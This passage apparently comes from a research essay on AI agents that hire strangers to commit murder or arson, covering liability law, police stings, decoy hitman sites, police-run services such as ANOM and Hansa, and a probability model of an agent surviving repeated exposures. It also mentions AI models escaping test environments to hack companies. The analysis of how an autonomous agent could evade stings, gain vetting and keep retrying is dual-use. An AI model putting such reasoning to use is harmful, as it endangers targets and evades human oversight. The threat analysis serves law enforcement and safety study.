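The proposals for users are easier to defend than those for workers. A user chooses to run the agent, sets its goal and can switch it off. A worker who carries a parcel across town usually cannot find out what it is for, and punishing him would discourage honest people from taking errands without making criminals much easier to catch. Krook also suggests a milder duty for workers to take reasonable care, which seems closer to what most people would consider fair. It would cover someone who accepts a huge transfer of money from a stranger without asking why.

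Krook's table leaves out the job platform, although it is often the only party besides the agent that can see more than one of the tasks. He does discuss a system that would require an agent to identify itself and its owner before using a platform. This would help with the unknown user and give honest workers someone to sue. It depends on platforms refusing agents without an owner, which they might not do unless the law requires it.

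The law on liability was still unsettled well into 2026. In August, after AI models had broken out of their test environments and hacked other companies, *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reported that the law had no clear answer. In September, *Welcome to the Age of AI Crime and Punishment* (Fitzgerald, 2026) recommended a long Bloomberg Businessweek feature by Evan Ratliff on the same uncertainty in American courts. Both cover what agents did themselves, so they offer little guidance on a crime that an agent divides among people.

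Private rules have also changed, with some ending and others being added. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a long-established site for small online tasks, banned illegal jobs and the collection of workers' personal information, but its owner announced that it would close on 30 September 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, includes guidelines for agents and allows the company to suspend users who break its rules. Such a policy can stop a client who uses Anthropic's models if the company notices what he is doing. It has no effect on someone running an altered model on his own computer. The job platform may be the first company able to refuse that client.

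## How police stings change the odds

A violent crime usually needs at least one competent person, and a buyer without criminal contacts has to find that person among strangers. Some will be undercover officers, and others will go to the police. Officers pose as hired killers, decoy websites collect requests for murder, and in a few cases police have secretly run an entire service that criminals relied on.

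### Officers posing as hired killers

An undercover agent posing as a killer usually enters a plot because someone else has refused the job. In January 2019 Jon Mark Wilson, a Missouri man facing sexual abuse charges, asked someone to arrange the murder of his alleged victim. That person went to the police and helped set up a meeting with an undercover agent. *Sedalia Man Sentenced for Murder for Hire* (2022), a statement by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Missouri, says that Wilson paid the agent $2,000, promised another $5,000 after the murder and bought him the shotgun shells. Police stopped Wilson as he drove away, and he got ten years in prison.

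Some of the people who report these plots have criminal ties themselves. The FBI's *Murder for Hire* (2007) describes four cases, and in each the man the client wanted as the killer reported the plan, in one case through his mother. One had met the client in jail, and another was a drug associate to whom the client had offered crack cocaine. The FBI chose these cases to illustrate its successes, so they don't show how often people report such offers. They do show that someone with a criminal past may still report a plot, at least when the intended victims include a seven-year-old girl.

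Nobody knows how many murder-for-hire plots there are, and few organisations keep records of them. The FBI worked between 70 and 90 cases a year in the mid-2000s, including 78 in the 2006 fiscal year. A later CBS News article, *Murder-for-hire*, gives an average of 26 a year over five years, but its figure covers only plots that amount to a federal offence, so the difference may not be a real decline.

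Michael Staley, a Los Angeles detective, told CBS News that he had investigated 128 cases in 16 years. He thought murder was a real threat in about one in six of them. Many clients changed their minds after a few weeks, or only wanted the target hurt. Stings therefore prevent fewer murders than the number of cases suggests. An AI agent might be less likely to back out, in which case more of its plots would be serious.

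Clients are also easy to fool. Jack Ballentine, a former investigator in Phoenix, says all 24 of his murder-for-hire cases that went to court led to indictments. He worked out what each client expected a killer to look like and played that part, often a biker or a mobster from television. A language model may be just as easy to convince, because it was trained on far more crime fiction than any of Ballentine's clients had read and has probably never dealt with a real killer.

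An AI agent would also struggle to tell whether a murder had taken place. The IRS's *CEO of cross-border currency exchange business arrested in murder-for-hire plot* (2026) describes Marcos Kleiman, who allegedly laundered money for undercover agents posing as drug dealers. According to the complaint, he also asked them to kidnap and kill a businessman for $40,000. In July 2026, five months after first contacting him, they showed him three photographs and a video of the supposed killing. He paid the rest of the fee the next day, and agents arrested him the day after that. If the allegations are true, he did business with the agents for months without realizing who they were, and staged pictures persuaded him to pay. An AI agent that accepted photographs as proof would make the same mistake.

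A buyer is still at risk after the crime, because police can work back from the person who committed it. In California, officers and informants pose as cellmates to get suspects to talk. These "Perkins operations" have helped secure hundreds of murder convictions, according to CalMatters (2026), although judges, scholars and defence lawyers call them coercive and warn of false confessions. A hired attacker who knows his client only by a screen name can still reveal that someone hired him, even if he can say little about who it was.

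### Decoy websites

Bob Innes, a Californian, registered RentAHitman.com in 2005 for an ordinary web business that never started. He later found hundreds of messages in the site's inbox, and in 2010 one came from a woman who wanted three relatives murdered. He passed it on, and police arrested her. Innes has since run the site as a parody, with a privacy notice that cites the "Hitman Information Privacy and Protection Act of 1964".

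When a request looks serious, Innes asks whether the sender still wants the service and would like to speak to a "field operative". If they say yes, he contacts the police, as he told Liz Kreutz for *How Bay Area man's 'Rent-a-Hitman' site is leading to arrests* (2021). He said that about 10% of the messages had led to investigations and that the site had prevented 150 murders. The second figure is hard to accept because he had received about 700 requests by then, so there would have been about 70 investigations, and each would have had to prevent about two murders. Business Insider, citing People magazine, reports over two dozen arrests.

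The site catches would-be killers, among others. Josiah Garcia, a 21-year-old Air National Guardsman, applied for a job through it in February 2023. According to Fortune (2023), he allegedly accepted $5,000 to kill a fictional target and told an undercover FBI agent that he was excited to begin. A man already looking for a stranger to hire him is an ideal recruit for an anonymous buyer. Decoys that catch such people make recruiting harder for an AI buyer, even if it never visits the site.

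An AI agent that searched the web would quickly learn that RentAHitman is a parody. People still fall for it. East Idaho News' *Local woman arrested after allegedly hiring hitman from parody website* reports a federal case in which the supposed hitman was again an undercover agent. An AI agent would have more trouble recognizing a decoy that no journalist had written about.

Sites run by swindlers can also end up working like decoys. In January 2026 police in Romania arrested two suspects over a bogus murder-for-hire site, according to *Dark web arrests in Romania linked to portal which offered services* (2026), a statement from ERSOU, the English regional police unit that led the investigation. Chris Monteiro, who exposed the Besa Mafia site, says the orders he collected from it and its successors had led to almost 40 convictions by 2025. The calculation in the section on contract killing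 assumed that frauds keep the deposit and say nothing. This understated the buyer's risk, because a fraud's records can reach the police even if he says nothing.

### When police run the service

Police who control a whole service can read what everyone on it is planning, whereas a decoy catches only the people who come to it with a request.

The largest example is ANOM, a brand of phone that could only send encrypted messages to other ANOM phones. The FBI secretly ran the company and received a copy of every message. According to *FBI's Encrypted Phone Platform Infiltrated Hundreds of Criminal Syndicates*, an announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of California, distributors sold more than 12,000 devices to over 300 criminal groups. Police had made 800 arrests when they ended the operation in June 2021. The same office's *All Extradited Distributors of ANOM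 Hardened Encrypted Devices Plead Guilty* put the total at about 1,200 in February 2025, or roughly one arrest for every ten phones. It also reports that the operation prevented more than 150 threats to life, but not how many of these were paid killings.

ANOM spread through personal trust. The Australian Federal Police's *Operation Ironside* explains that customers had to know a criminal to get a phone, and that well-known organised crime figures vouched for the app. They seem to have been sincere, but they were wrong. Vouching is the check most likely to get an AI buyer accepted, but it can also let the police in, as it did with ANOM, because the person vouching may not know the police are involved.

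Police can still use the messages years later. The Australian news agency AAP reports that a new wave of raids brought ANOM arrests in South Australia alone to 164. AAP also reports that Australia's High Court unanimously rejected a challenge over the use of the evidence. A provider who discusses a job on such a service can't assume he is safe just because nobody has arrested him yet.

ANOM belonged to the FBI from the start, whereas Hansa was a real darknet drug market before Dutch police secretly took it over in June 2017. They impersonated its administrators and collected usernames and passwords, according to the Associated Press (2017). In early July the FBI closed AlphaBay, a much larger market, without announcing it, and AlphaBay's users looked for another market. Europol's director, quoted by Krebs on Security (2017), said the number of users on Hansa rose eightfold.

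Dutch police closed Hansa on 20 July. DutchNews.nl (2017) reported that by then they had monitored more than 50,000 transactions, passed about 10,000 foreign buyers' addresses to Europol, and given over 500 Dutch addresses to couriers and postal services so they could stop deliveries. Seven months later, DEA (2018) announced that officers were visiting suspected buyers at home in the United States and the Netherlands.

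An AI agent has no home address for police to visit, but anyone who orders an attack has to identify the target. Police who control the service therefore learn who or what to protect, even if they never identify the buyer.

### Do the markets recover?

If criminals move to another site when a market closes, an AI buyer can follow them there. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019) found that closures reduce trade only temporarily, whether the cause is a police raid or an exit scam. The most active users move quickly, and closures mainly affect people who trade little. But data from a closed market can still lead police to people who used it. In May 2025 police announced another 270 arrests, in an operation called RapTor. According to the Department of Justice's *Law Enforcement Seize Record Amounts of Illegal Drugs*, these included sellers, buyers and administrators in ten countries.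 Notes de Seguretat's *270 arrested in a global operation against the dark web* (2025) reports that investigators found the suspects through data from four markets that police had already taken down.

Trust may recover more slowly than trade. In *Lost in the Dream?* (2018), van Wegberg and Verburgh studied 220 sellers who joined Dream Market, the next market leader, in the two months around the closures. Half had sold only on AlphaBay, 2% only on Hansa and 8% on both. The other 40% had no visible history. Some were probably beginners, but the researchers think many were established sellers who had abandoned their old names and reputations. A handful who tried this left enough traces for the researchers to link them to their old accounts.

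The small share of sellers who came from Hansa is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hansa was much smaller than AlphaBay and fewer would have come from it anyway. Two-thirds of the sellers with a known history also kept their usernames and encryption keys, which suggests many were not very frightened.

*A Qualitative Evaluation of Two Different Law Enforcement Approaches* (Bradley and Stringhini, 2019) compared the Hansa operation with Hyperion, an earlier campaign in which police mostly warned suspected users by letter, by phone or in person. Swedish police said they had spoken to 3,000 suspects. On two Reddit forums about darknet markets, discussion fell slightly in the week of Hyperion. In the week beginning 13 July 2017, when users learned that the FBI was behind AlphaBay's closure, posts rose from 10,122 to 15,523. The increase is evidence of alarm but not of a change in behaviour,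 because people who discussed the operation may have kept buying drugs, and some may never have used a market.

All these studies concern sites that mostly sell drugs. A customer who loses faith in one seller can test another with a small order, but someone who wants a person attacked has no similarly small test, so a loss of trust may do more lasting damage to trade in violence. The lack of such a test also makes an AI buyer's search harder when many sellers have no history, because it can't tell a careful professional with a new name from a swindler or a police officer.

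### What a sting does to software

Stings deter some people from ordering crimes and put others in prison. An AI agent acting alone faces no prison sentence, but a sting can still stop a particular plot. The table separates these effects, and its entries are inferences because no published case involves a sting against such an agent.

| Effect of a sting | On a person who uses an agent | On an agent acting alone |
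|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Works if he believes police could identify him | Little, unless the agent concludes that the plan would fail |
| Imprisonment | Stops him from trying again | None, though a company could shut the agent down |
| Interception | The attack doesn't happen | The same |
| Lost money | He loses what he has paid | The same, and it may have no way to earn more |
| Evidence | May convict him | May reveal which company's model it runs on and who has helped it |
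| Warning | Police can protect the target | The same |

Losing money to a sting may matter more to an AI agent than to a person. Kleiman allegedly paid undercover agents the full $40,000 before his arrest. A person with a business can replace that money, but an AI agent with a fixed budget could not afford many such losses.

A person who hides behind an agent may feel safer than he is. An undercover officer talking to the agent has a full copy of the conversation, and police can then ask the companies that handled the messages and payments who their customer was. The threat of prison therefore still deters him if he knows police can do this. If he wrongly believes that software makes him untraceable, the threat won't stop him from ordering the crime, though he may still be convicted.

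Of a sting's effects, the warning to the target depends least on who the buyer is. Police only need to know who the target is and act in time, as the failed warning in the Allwine case shows.

### Warier providers and police AI personas

Stings also affect criminals whom police never approach. The American prosecutors who announced the ANOM operation said they wanted to "shatter any confidence" in the encrypted phones that criminals use. In the first example in the section on screening, the provider could accept only about a 1% chance that the client was an officer. A few well-publicised stings could easily push his estimate above that. He would then turn away every stranger, including an AI buyer, which has no way to show him that it is not an officer.

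Publicity about stings may do little to deter reckless recruits. The teenagers whom the GRIMM taskforce has been finding since April 2025 accepted jobs from strangers years after the ANOM sting made news around the world. Publicity therefore probably scares off cautious providers and leaves an AI buyer with reckless ones, swindlers and the police.

AI could let police run many more undercover accounts. In April 2025, 404 Media and Wired reported that an American company, Massive Blue, was selling police forces AI personas that talk to suspects online, including a fake protester. The reporters knew of no arrests that had resulted from the personas, so their reporting is evidence that police are willing to buy such tools but doesn't show that the tools work.

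If AI-run police personas do work, they would take away part of an AI buyer's main advantage, which is that it can easily write to thousands of strangers. Police could also create thousands of fake providers, each able to keep up a conversation for weeks. An officer would still have to take over if a client wanted to meet in person, but an anonymous AI buyer would never ask to.

A persona that only answers people who are already looking for a killer resembles an ordinary undercover officer. One that approaches lonely teenagers and proposes crimes could lead them to offend when they otherwise wouldn't have, and software could do this to many people before a supervisor noticed.

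Recent history suggests that many criminals would respond to stings by looking for a safer service before limiting themselves to people they know. When police dismantled the encrypted phone networks EncroChat and Sky Global in 2020 and 2021, demand for ANOM grew. But customers already needed a criminal contact to get an ANOM phone, so even this online trade relied partly on personal contacts. If AI personas become common, introductions will matter more, because a persona can imitate a stranger much more easily than someone's relative.

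Dealing through acquaintances is not a complete defence against stings either. *Cop Describes First Time He Went Undercover as a Hit Man* (Paparella, Brown and Valiente, 2014) describes Nicole Faccenda, a New Jersey woman who wanted her boyfriend's new partner killed. A relative of the boyfriend introduced her to a supposed killer, who was an agent from a federal undercover squad. She met him in a supermarket car park in 2011 and got ten years. According to the DEA's *Undercover Operation Reveals Inmates Plan To Commit Murder*, a prisoner in New York State asked other inmates about hiring a killer in 2014, and the man who came to see him was also an agent. Still, a provider who deals only with people he knows shuts out an AI buyer almost completely, even if he remains at some risk himself.

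### The argument from unlimited attempts

The best reason to think that stings won't stop an AI agent is that it can keep trying. Let *p* be the chance that one approach ends in a completed crime, and *q* the chance that it exposes the plot to the police first. Any other approach simply fails, and the agent tries again. The chance that success comes before the first exposure is

*p* / (*p* + *q*)

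This is the formula from the section on contract killing, but its terms are broader because exposure can now come through an officer, an informant, a decoy or records seized from a scam. With illustrative values of 1% for *p* and 20% for *q*, the chance is about 5%.

But exposure need not end the plot. Police can't arrest an ownerless agent, and it may be able to continue under another name. If it can survive until its *k*th exposure, its chance of success is

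1 − [*q* / (*p* + *q*)]^*k*

The table uses the same illustrative values and assumes that each attempt is independent of the others.

| Exposure that ends the plot | Chance of a completed crime before it |
|---|---|
| First | 5% |
| Third | 14% |
| Tenth | 39% |
| Twentieth | 62% |

On these figures, an agent's chance of success is poor on a single attempt but fairly good if it can keep trying. Anyone assessing the threat should therefore ask how many exposures an agent could survive, as well as how likely each one is.

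The independence assumption, however, is far too favorable to the agent. A first exposure can give police an account name, a payment, a set of messages and a target, which they can then look for elsewhere. Payments from the same source may connect accounts that otherwise look unrelated. Similar wording is a weaker clue, because many people use the same AI models, but it is more useful when the messages also describe the same job. Van Wegberg and Verburgh linked sellers to their old identities even though those sellers had a strong reason to start afresh.

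The target matters even more. If an agent wants one particular person dead, police can protect that person after the first exposure, which makes every later attempt harder. Suppose each exposure halves *p* and leaves *q* unchanged. The chance of success before the tenth exposure is then about 9% instead of 39%, and surviving ten or a hundred more exposures would add almost nothing to that chance. An agent that only wants fires somewhere in a city loses less from each exposure, because it can switch to an unguarded building.

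Warier providers would lower the odds further. If stings made half of the real providers stop answering strangers, *p* would start at 0.5%. Even with independent attempts, the chance of success before the first exposure would fall to about 2%, and the chance of success before the tenth would fall to about 22%.

The odds depend on the ratio of *p* to *q*, which nobody has measured and which must vary widely between crimes. The values above may suit a search for a contract killer, but *p* could be much higher for arson by a reckless teenager. If an approach were as likely to end in a fire as in exposure, the agent would have an even chance of success before police learned anything. Police catch many of the young recruits in Europe, but an arrest after the attack comes too late for the victim and doesn't count towards *q*. To raise *q* for these crimes, police need to know about the offer before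 the recruit acts, either because they made it themselves or because a friend, a parent or the recruit reported it.
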